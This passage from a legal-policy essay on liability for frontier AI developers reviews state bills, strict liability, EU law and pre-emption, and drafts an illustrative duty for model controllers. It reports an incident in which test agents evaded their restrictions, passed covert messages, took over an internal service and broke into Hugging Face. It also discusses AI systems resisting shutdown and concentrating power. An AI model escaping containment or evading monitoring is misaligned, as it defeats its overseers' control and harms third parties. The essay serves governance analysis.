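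Under the bill, a developer that releases its model weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years of the release. A stranger's misuse would not automatically excuse the developer, which answers the argument that a company no longer controls a model it has given away. The reason for the five-year limit is less clear, since the copies do not expire and the bill sets no comparable limit for a model that stays on a company's own servers.

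The bill would apply if the harm affected a resident of the state, or if someone could use the model there. "Any person" who suffered catastrophic harm could sue. Read literally, the bill would let someone in Kenya sue in an Illinois court over an epidemic in Nairobi, as long as the model was also available in Chicago. No other American law or bill in the table comes as close to treating humanity as the beneficiary. Judges would probably resist such a claim, because American courts are reluctant to apply one state's law to events abroad.

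The draft needs more work before a legislature could adopt it. Its rules on published weights and on exemptions refer to a "high-capability AI model", which it never defines. A companion, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), more conventionally treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

### Who is left out

The institute's summary says that companies that "train or control" frontier models would be liable, but the bill is narrower. To be liable, a developer must have carried out or directed a training run above the limit and must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. An investment fund that bought a bankrupt laboratory's model and ran it carelessly would control the model, but would not be a frontier developer unless it had also done such training. The three state laws have the same gap, because each defines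 a frontier developer as someone who trains a model or starts training one.

In the chain of ownership from the first section, the bill would make the laboratory liable. It would exempt the fund with 30% of the parent company as a passive investor. It would also exempt the cloud company that supplies the chips and the bank that let the model move money, although both could still face claims under other law. Lenders, licensors, universities, ordinary users and individual board members would also be exempt.

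The parent company would be liable only if it had day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. A parent could reduce its risk by staying out of safety decisions, which is the same bad incentive that Bestfoods creates. The OpenAI Foundation's committee can halt a release, but it is uncertain whether the Foundation has day-to-day managerial authority. If it does, using its power to protect the public could expose it to liability for the harm it failed to prevent.

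A good reason to exempt most downstream businesses is that, according to the institute, developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that cannot test or repair the model. The bill would void clauses that make others cover a developer's losses under it. It would also let victims collect the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, leaving the developers to divide the cost among themselves. But a bank may know much better than the developer what will happen when an agent gets access to its payment system, and exempting the bank removes one reason for it to be careful.

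### Why strict liability should make a developer careful

Under a negligence rule, a company does not pay for harm it causes if it took the precautions a court considers reasonable. It has little financial reason to do more, such as inventing a better way to contain its agents or training fewer dangerous models. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it took those precautions, so it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no judge would have thought to require.

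Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion. Better containment would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected harm by $2.5 billion. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would buy the containment.

Suppose the company is worth only $50 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. Strangers bear the other $4.5 billion of the expected cost.

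| | Company able to pay in full | Company worth $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at a 1% chance | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected cost at a 0.5% chance | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving from better containment | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Is it worth $1 billion to the company? | Yes | No |

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Beyond $50 billion, further harm costs the company nothing, so it has no financial reason to prefer a $50 billion accident to one a hundred times worse. The real position may be worse than the table suggests. Most of an AI company's value lies in expected future sales, and those could disappear on the day of the disaster. (The table also leaves out motives other than money. Executives presumably do not want to kill anyone, and they live among the possible victims.)

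The model bill does nothing about this. It neither requires insurance nor provides for punitive damages (damages above the victim's loss). It also applies strict liability only to catastrophes, where the developer is least likely to be able to pay. For this company, the rule would work as intended for harm between roughly $1 billion and $50 billion. That range includes many terrible events, but not most of what people mean by harm to humanity.

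### Weil's answer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would also make developers strictly liable. If an AI system caused harm that its owner could pay for, but the same failure could easily have caused a disaster the owner could not pay for, he would have the court add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Courts normally must find malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but Weil would remove that requirement.

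The $50 billion company would never pay for $4.5 billion of the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose the same weakness in its containment also creates a 10% chance of a smaller accident that does $1 billion of damage. Punitive damages of $45 billion after such an accident would restore the missing incentive, since 10% of $45 billion is $4.5 billion. The company would owe $46 billion, which it could just afford. If better containment halved both risks, it would now be worth far more to the company than the $1 billion it costs.

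The method works only if smaller accidents are fairly common, which in this example means at least about nine times as likely as the disaster. If the smaller accident had only a 5% chance, the punitive damages would have to be $90 billion, which the company could not pay either. The method also assumes that the same precautions prevent both the smaller accidents and the disaster. And a court needs a plaintiff, so a close call that hurt nobody would not produce any damages.

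American constitutional law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court held in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this award is 45 times the compensation. In a 2007 case against Philip Morris, the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A statute authorizing Weil's awards might help by giving developers fair warning, but it could not override the Constitution.

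Weil's second measure is compulsory insurance, scaled to how much harm a system could do. An insurer covering the full $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion a year if the 1% chance were annual. It would charge less for better containment. The company would then pay for the whole expected harm before any accident. But the coverage would be a thousand times what an American nuclear site must buy, and insurers have almost no history of AI disasters to base a price on. A more realistic $50 billion policy, on top of the company's own $50 billion, would raise its expected cost only to about $1 billion.

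If no insurer will sell the cover, compulsory insurance becomes a ban. Supporters can reply that a company that cannot get anyone to insure its worst risk should not impose that risk on the public without compensation. This reply is strong if insurers refuse because they have studied a model and found it dangerous, but weak if they refuse because they cannot tell whether it is dangerous, since the rule would then stop safe models too. Large companies could also find cover more easily than new ones.

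A broader objection is that strict liability discourages innovation. A developer earns only part of the benefit when its model makes a new medicine or scientific discovery possible. If it must also pay for all the harm, it will produce too little. A government could correct this with subsidies or prizes, which seems better than having accident victims subsidize research. But legislatures would have to fund these when they impose liability, and they often don't.

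Ramakrishnan (2026) makes a different criticism in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He considers liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" when it is the only control, because society relies on developers to discover the dangers, and a company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to investigate. This is a greater worry under negligence, where a company's knowledge can be used to show carelessness, than under strict liability, where it pays regardless of what it knew. But even under strict liability, warnings that the company ignored would embarrass it in court and could increase any punitive damages. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand.

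A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead have limited developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill was titled, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms begin at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, close to the model bill's threshold for strict liability. If such a developer was careless but not reckless, it would have been liable for smaller harms but not for critical ones. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). SB 315, which Illinois enacted, leaves existing claims intact.

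### Liability in Europe

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, which came closer to a duty on controllers than any other proposal in this section. The proposal defined operators by their control over the risk, whether they used the system themselves or supplied its data and continuing technical support. Operators could not have avoided liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously, and the operator using the system would have had to carry insurance.

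However, the Parliament would have capped compensation for death and injury at only €2 million per operation of a system. If one operation killed 100 people, their families would have shared that sum, or €20,000 per death. Such a cap makes insurance easy to buy but removes nearly all the incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

The European Commission did not adopt the plan. In September 2022 it instead proposed an AI liability directive based on fault. The directive would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system to do harm. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. That review never took place, because in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, seeing no prospect of agreement among the member states and the Parliament.

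The EU still has a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. A manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if a *defective* product causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. The directive also stops member states from capping a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries.

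The directive will help a person whom a faulty AI product injures at home. It would have done little for Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim and a model in internal testing is not yet on the market. A model that helps a customer design a virus when asked may also be hard to call defective. The directive also doesn't solve the problem of a manufacturer that cannot pay.

### The White House accord and federal law

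At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The promise about hacking is stronger than the three state laws in one respect, because an unintended break-in would violate it even if nobody was hurt. But no official can enforce it, and a company that broke it might at most face a claim that it had misled the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

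Congress could replace the state laws with a weaker federal one, or block them without replacing them. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Trump administration has since pressed state legislators, including Missouri's, to hold back on regulating AI, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. No known federal statute has displaced the three frontier laws.

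Several proposals could change that. In one week in June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft bill (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill to license outside assessors, followed a month later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that drafters of a possible federal bill are borrowing the main elements of the state laws. Such a law might simply extend the same duties to the whole country.

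The AI industry is divided over pre-emption, which would replace state rules with a national standard. Reuters reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the gift was personal. A nonprofit affiliated with the group has run advertisements supporting a national standard. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a group on the other side, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers pre-emption "too blunt".

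The wording of a pre-emption clause matters to victims because it can determine whether they lose ordinary claims for damages along with state regulations. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient from suing its maker under state law over the device's safety. If Congress adopted a similar clause for AI, federal safety rules could leave people with fewer rights than they have now, and the model bill would be useless even in a state that had passed it.

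### Harms that nobody counts

None of the American thresholds measures concentration of power. Suppose one company's models came to run most of a country's banks, newspapers and public offices, and the company used them to get favourable laws passed. Nobody would have died and no property would have been damaged. OpenAI's Charter promises not to "unduly concentrate power", but SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't mention this danger. All three also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, the institution best placed to misuse such power.

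People could also lose influence gradually without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent. If AI systems supply the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions may stop responding to people even if each decision to automate was reasonable. A law that counts harm by incident would not cover this loss, because no single incident causes it. The model bill's 12-month window is also too short, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove which developer caused the change.

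Lasting damage to public institutions is a little easier to recognize. AI agents might file so many plausible false claims that a court could no longer decide real ones, or circulate so much forged evidence during an election that losers stopped accepting the results. The immediate cost might be some overtime and new software, far below $1 billion. The model bill could cover such damage if a judge accepted that a court system is an asset whose disruption has a debilitating impact on public safety. It would probably not cover a slow decline in trust.

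European law comes closer to including these harms. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, notes that the risks companies must consider under the EU's Code of Practice include harm to democratic processes. METR's example safety framework (2025) lists "concentration of power" among the risks to society that a company should review. But reviewing a risk does not determine how much of it is acceptable. A company could assess its model's risk to democracy, judge it acceptable, and release the model, and the Commission would have no agreed measure to show that the company was wrong.

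Competition law suggests that some of this can be measured. Authorities use market shares and revenue to decide which mergers to examine, and many countries limit how much of the press or television one owner may control. Lawmakers could also limit one company's share of computing power, or how many essential public services may depend on its models. Such limits would be crude, and a company could gain influence in ways they don't cover. But three states have found a casualty count of 50, which is also a crude measure, useful enough to put into law.

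## How a duty on owners could be worded, and what it would catch

The three state laws on frontier AI do not cover owners that never trained a model, or attacks too small to count as catastrophic. Better wording could cover both. The clause below is an illustration that no legislature has considered, and a real statute would need definitions and exemptions that the clause leaves out.

### An illustrative clause

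> 1. This duty binds every controller of a frontier model. A controller is anyone who, alone or by agreement with others, can decide how to train, test, run, release or shut down the model, or can appoint most of the people who decide. Holding title to the model or a share of its profits does not by itself make anyone a controller. Each controller is responsible for what it had the power to decide, and stays bound until someone else who is subject to this duty takes over.
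> 2. A controller owes the duty to the public, including people who have never used the model and people in other countries.
> 3. A controller must take reasonable care that the model does not kill or seriously injure people, or help others do so, and does not enter or disrupt computer systems without permission.
> 4. A controller must always:
>    - (a) monitor agents while they run, including in tests;
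>    - (b) stop a run within 24 hours of the controller's staff learning that an agent has got around its restrictions, and restart only after someone independent of the team has approved the repair in writing;
>    - (c) report the event to the attorney general, and to anyone whose systems the agent reached, within 72 hours of learning of it;
>    - (d) keep the weights secure, and give the attorney general 30 days' notice before selling or publishing them.
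> 5. The attorney general enforces the duty. If the attorney general has not acted within 90 days of a written request, anyone harmed, or a nonprofit that exists to protect the public, may ask a court for an order.
> 6. A court may order a controller to suspend a run, make it safe, and compensate people whom a breach has harmed. For a breach of paragraph 4, it may also impose a penalty of up to 3% of the controller's worldwide annual revenue, and a penalty on any officer who had the power to prevent the breach but did not.

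**Title or control.** Paragraph 1 uses control rather than title because title is easy to dispute and transfer. The weights may have no legal owner, and a laboratory that feared liability could transfer any title to a subsidiary with no money. Outsiders also can't easily see who holds title. Florida's suit over ChatGPT names five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land, and California's names two, plus 100 unidentified defendants (a routine precaution in California). Control leaves better evidence, such as votes, contracts and orders to staff.

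The test of control comes from France's duty of vigilance, so a parent company could not avoid the duty by staying out of safety decisions. In the chain of ownership from the first section, the laboratory, its parent and the cloud company would all be controllers. The cloud company would qualify because it can cut the model's power, but a real statute would have to excuse it from monitoring agents it cannot see.

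The fund that owns 30% of the parent would not be a controller unless it had agreed with other investors on how to vote. A rule based on profits would cover the fund and give victims another defendant to collect from. But an investor without access to the building cannot monitor an agent or stop a run. A legislature that wants investors to contribute could charge them a levy or require insurance, and leave the duty to act with those who can carry it out.

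A test of control is hard to apply to abandoned models. If a laboratory collapses and leaves its model running on a rented server, there may be nobody making decisions about it. The duty therefore stays with the last controller, much as the owner of a closed nuclear plant remains responsible for the site.

Paragraph 2 protects the public at large, as public nuisance law does, and it also protects people abroad. It does not use the word "fiduciary", which OpenAI uses in its Charter, because a court can more easily judge whether a company took care not to hurt people than whether it served all of them loyally.

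Paragraph 3 has no casualty threshold, because the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and would have fallen far below California's threshold. Minor incidents therefore count too. In their complaint against five AI developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits list an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. That is entry without permission, but it hardly deserves the same penalty as an attack by 700 agents, so a judge would have to set a lower one.

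The standard combines reasonable care with listed steps. A duty of result, like the strict liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, mostly takes effect after the harm, and only up to what the company can pay. A bare list has a different weakness. Australia's reviewer found that people deeply involved in compliance felt little connection to what the law protects. The penalties apply only to the listed steps because France's Constitutional Council struck out fines for a duty it found too vague. The rule on stopping a run resembles the American nuclear regulator's closure of Peach Bottom before any accident.

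An attorney general would enforce the clause, as in California's nuisance suit. If the state does not act within a waiting period, modeled on the one in the French law, others can. The clause does not follow Delaware's rule for public benefit corporations, under which only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the public benefit. A specialized commission would be better at judging whether a repair is adequate, but the clause can work before a legislature creates one.

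The 3% penalty comes from the EU AI Act. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The clause adds a penalty to compensation because compensation alone would have cost OpenAI little after an attack in which the victim's known losses were small.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI Group PBC ran the tests, so it was a controller. The OpenAI Foundation was one too, because it appoints the company's directors. Owning shares did not by itself make the other shareholders controllers. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, which shows that a team noticed agents getting around their restrictions more than six weeks before the attack.

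| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission | OpenAI had 24 hours to stop the run |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents in a cyber test and decided not to stop it | Breach of 4(b) by 28 June and, without a report, of 4(c) by 30 June |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and took it offline | Another report due by 8 July |
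| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | Breach of 4(b) unless someone independent had approved the repair |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Compensation, if a breach led to the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | In time, on OpenAI's account of when it found out |

An enforcer would do best to rely on 28 June. The May date is approximate, and OpenAI could argue that one team had seen an isolated fault. On 27 June, the responders knew that agents were passing messages through an internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but still advised that the run did not have to stop.

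OpenAI may have broken the monitoring rule even earlier, since it has admitted gaps in how it watched its agents. It would also struggle to argue that it took reasonable care, because it found that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It left those guardrails out of the tests, which gave it even more reason to watch the agents.

Compensation would be harder to win. According to OpenAI, the agents that reached Hugging Face used a different, previously unknown flaw, so stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack. The restart on 7 July matters more, because the attack arose from the tests that followed. An independent reviewer who checked only the repaired flaw might have approved the restart. But on 8 July agents found a new way to leave one another messages, so a reviewer who had required a closely monitored trial could have seen the problem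 within about a day.

If OpenAI had reported the June event by the deadline, the attorney general would have known about it 11 days before the attack. He could have asked a judge for an emergency order suspending cyber tests that lacked safeguards and requiring OpenAI to preserve its records and have the repair checked. But he would have needed to move much faster than he did. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The rule requiring OpenAI to stop a run on its own initiative is therefore more useful in an emergency than the attorney general's power to ask for an order.

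A reporting deadline also depends on when the company finds out. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, the day before it informed Hugging Face, but the California Attorney General's Office alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control. A company that monitors its agents less will learn of an escape later and can then report it later without missing the deadline, so the reporting rule needs to be paired with the monitoring rule.

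Hugging Face might never have enforced the duty itself. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent is irrelevant to whether a company took reasonable care, but a victim in the same industry as the offender may prefer not to sue.

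The Foundation's position is less clear, because it did not run the tests. It would have broken paragraph 3 only if reasonable care required its safety committee to make sure it received warnings like the one on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that even the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July.

### Personal liability for officers and directors

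A company pays its penalties with its shareholders' money, so the people who took the risk may lose nothing. Paragraph 6 therefore lets a court penalize officers as well. It adapts the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which American courts developed mainly in food and drug cases.

In United States v. Park (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. John Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". But the Food and Drug Administration had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, and largely the same people were responsible for both. Inspectors found rodents in Baltimore in late 1971 and still found signs of them in March 1972.

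The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he knew about the violation or took part in it. If an executive claims he was powerless, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts, but later courts have been harsher. In 2016 a federal appeal court upheld three-month jail sentences for the owner of an Iowa egg company and his son, who helped run it, after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak.

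At OpenAI, this approach would cover a manager who had the power to stop the June run or keep the tests closed in July, but not a junior employee who could only give advice. Sam Altman presumably had that power as chief executive. He could say that he relied on specialists, but after 5 July the company had a warning much like the letter Park received about Philadelphia.

Punishing an executive every time a capable agent escapes its test environment would be unfair, because nobody knows how to guarantee that it stays there, whereas food companies know how to keep rodents out of a warehouse. The Supreme Court partly answered this objection in Park by accepting that the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". The clause goes further by penalizing officers only for failing to take the listed steps, such as stopping a run. Some executives would probably still respond by arranging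 not to have the authority to take those steps, or by putting less in writing.

Florida is already trying to hold Altman personally liable in its civil suit over ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses him and OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. No court is known to have decided whether he is liable.

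In the 1996 Caremark case, Delaware's courts developed a separate duty for directors to oversee their company. Directors break this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they knowingly ignore problems reported through it.

In *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine of the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for staying informed about food safety, so directors never heard the warnings that managers received. The court let a shareholder's claim proceed, although Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019)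 explains that nominal compliance did not show that the board was monitoring safety. Similarly, an AI company's board could not rely on having published the safety framework that California requires as proof that it was monitoring safety.

These claims are hard to win because plaintiffs must show bad faith. According to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), this means that directors were "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored red flags. OpenAI has a safety committee and a written framework, so a court would be less likely to find that its directors had set up no system. If the warnings in May and June never reached the directors, the directors could not have knowingly ignored them.

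The duty also protects the company more than the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The OpenAI Foundation, as a large shareholder, could bring such a claim against the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board and would be among the defendants.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute and backed by a broad coalition, goes beyond civil penalties and calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI systems that cause catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children. It also opposes letting AI serve as a "liability shield" for the people who deploy it. Finally, it calls for time limits on lawsuits to allow for harms that emerge slowly, which would help with the time-limit problem that ended Elon Musk's case.

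*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the declaration's supporters, who range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and include unions and religious groups. In a poll on the declaration's principles, 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Hardin gives no figure for support for criminal penalties, so the poll is weak evidence that Americans want to imprison executives.

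A criminal law that applies only after a catastrophe would also come too late for the victims, and an executive might assume that the catastrophe would never happen. Park committed his offence before anyone was reported ill. Penalizing an officer for refusing to stop a dangerous run seems a better deterrent than threatening prison after thousands of deaths, and prosecutors could prove the refusal more easily.

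### A lawful accumulation of power

Now suppose no agent ever escapes. An AI company sells its models to willing customers and obeys every law. After ten years, its software runs most of a country's payrolls, bank loans and benefit offices, and the company's political donations help decide close elections.

Venture capital is already concentrated in a few companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, and that half of it, or roughly 45% of the national total, was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investment has also helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

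The company in this example is plainly a controller under the clause and owes the public a duty. But it has not broken paragraph 3, because its models have not injured anyone or entered any system without permission. It could also take every step in paragraph 4 while its power grew.

A legislature could add OpenAI's phrase "unduly concentrate power" to the list of harms, but a court would have trouble applying it. The harm would build up over many contracts, so the court could not say which one breached the duty, or when. Reasonable care would be hard to define when the harm consists of thousands of sales that the customers wanted. The attorney general would also have a reason not to sue a company whose success helps pay for the state's services. Bonta sued OpenAI despite this, but over a specific attack with a known date and victim.

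American law also protects much of what the company is doing. Competition law generally allows a company to win a monopoly by offering a better product, and the Supreme Court held in 1961 that it also allowed railroads to campaign together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. In Citizens United (2010), the Court held that corporations have a constitutional right to spend money independently on elections, which a state statute could not override.

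The Pro-Human AI Declaration addresses this danger more directly. The Future of Life Institute and its allies want to avoid AI monopolies and oppose any development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". But they don't define a monopoly or say how to tell whether a development would do this.

OpenAI shares the stated aim. Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed". They argue for releasing AI widely, but one company can still control a model that a billion people use.

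After leaving the bench, Strine proposed a broader duty in *Confronting AI’s Ethical Mirror Test* (2025), under which company leaders "shall" consider workers, consumers, communities, the environment and the societies they affect, as well as shareholders. Directors would then have to consider the effects of lawful decisions too, such as taking on another government department as a customer. He argues that binding regulation is still needed alongside good governance, because without legal limits shareholders will press even scrupulous leaders to keep up with less scrupulous competitors.

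The clause could help a little if paragraph 4 also required controllers to report which essential services depend on their models and to let customers leave within a fixed time. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a competitor. Such rules would make dependence easier to see and to end, but a legislature would still have to set a numerical limit on how much power is too much, and the company could lobby against it.

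### Legal objections

If a court suspended a model worth $10 billion, its owner might argue that the state had taken its property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. The plaintiff in Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Supreme Court held that a regulation is a taking if it removes all of the land's economic value, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

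The best reply is in the same decision, where the court said that owners of personal property, unlike owners of land, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. The court also said the state would owe nothing for ordering the removal of a nuclear plant found to stand on an earthquake fault. A model that keeps escaping from its test environment is a similar case, and an order to repair the environment would leave the model with most of its value.

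Inspections are harder to defend. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), a California regulation let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the court held that this was a taking even though the farmers kept their land. A law that placed government inspectors inside a laboratory might face the same challenge. But the court allowed inspections that are a reasonable condition of a permit, which is an argument for licensing. The clause avoids most of the problem because the controller chooses its own independent reviewer.

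**Free speech.** American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they have also let governments regulate what code does. In 2001 a federal appeal court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any ideas it expressed. Most of the clause concerns conduct, such as watching agents and stopping tests. The rule on publishing weights is more vulnerable because courts distrust any official check before publication, although the rule requires only notice, not permission.

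The law on a model's output is less settled. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Other judges may disagree. An attorney general would probably lose if they used paragraph 3 against a model's political opinions, but would have a much stronger case if the model had given detailed help with making a weapon.

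**Moving or selling abroad.** A company might escape the duty by leaving. A state can respond by setting conditions on sales within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. A similar rule would apply to foreign AI companies with American customers. It would not apply to a laboratory that sold nothing in the state and only tested its models abroad. If that laboratory's agents attacked Californians, a California court might order it to pay but could collect only from assets within the court's reach.

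Under paragraph 1, selling a model to a buyer the law does not cover does not release the seller from the duty, so the seller has a reason to choose the buyer carefully. The attorney general also gets 30 days' notice of the sale but would have to persuade a judge to block it. American nuclear law is stricter because a sale cannot go ahead without the regulator's consent.

The clause applies to the decision to publish a model's weights, because no owner can recall them once they are public. A company that skipped obvious tests before releasing a model that could help design a virus would have broken paragraph 3 on the day of the release. If it had tested carefully and a criminal later removed the safeguards, it would probably owe nothing. Anyone who runs a copy is a controller of that copy, but enforcing the duty against thousands of anonymous users is unrealistic. A legislature could add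 duties for the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, which would help with large operators but not with someone who has a copy at home.

**State-owned systems.** A government might own the most dangerous model. An American state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without Congress's consent, and foreign governments are immune from many lawsuits. A legislature can at least bind its own agencies, and the public trust doctrine shows that courts will enforce a duty that falls mainly on the state.

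International law has a version of the old maxim against injuring one's neighbour. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. It reasoned that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. The principle would suit AI agents that attack systems across a border, but the tribunal could decide the case only because both countries had agreed to arbitration.

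### If AI systems had legal rights

The clause assumes that a person or company is responsible for every AI system. Salib and Goldstein's proposal in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024) would weaken this assumption by giving highly autonomous AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring certain basic claims when someone wrongs them.

Their aim is to protect people. If an AI system has goals that conflict with ours, we will want to switch it off, and it will have reason to resist. Each side then does best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the system would not deter it, because it already expects us to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off would not help either, because we could not credibly promise to respect that right.

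Trade could change these incentives. An AI system might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power, and repeated exchanges would give both sides something to lose from a conflict. Once a system owned property, the law could also fine it. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system might instead use its rights to gain power and push people aside, and that trade would stop protecting people if they had nothing left to offer that AI systems wanted. They expect that to take longer than many people think.

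They do not propose releasing owners from liability, but the rights could have that effect. A company might argue that the AI system should pay for its own wrongs, even if the system has very little money. A system that earned money and rented its own servers might eventually have no controller. The Pro-Human AI Declaration rejects legal personhood for AI, as several states already do by statute.

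A legislature trying the proposal could keep the controller liable alongside the system, just as an employer is often liable alongside an employee. That would preserve the duty while somebody could still shut the system down. But Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with systems powerful enough to resist shutdown, and a duty on owners would do little once the owner has permanently lost control.
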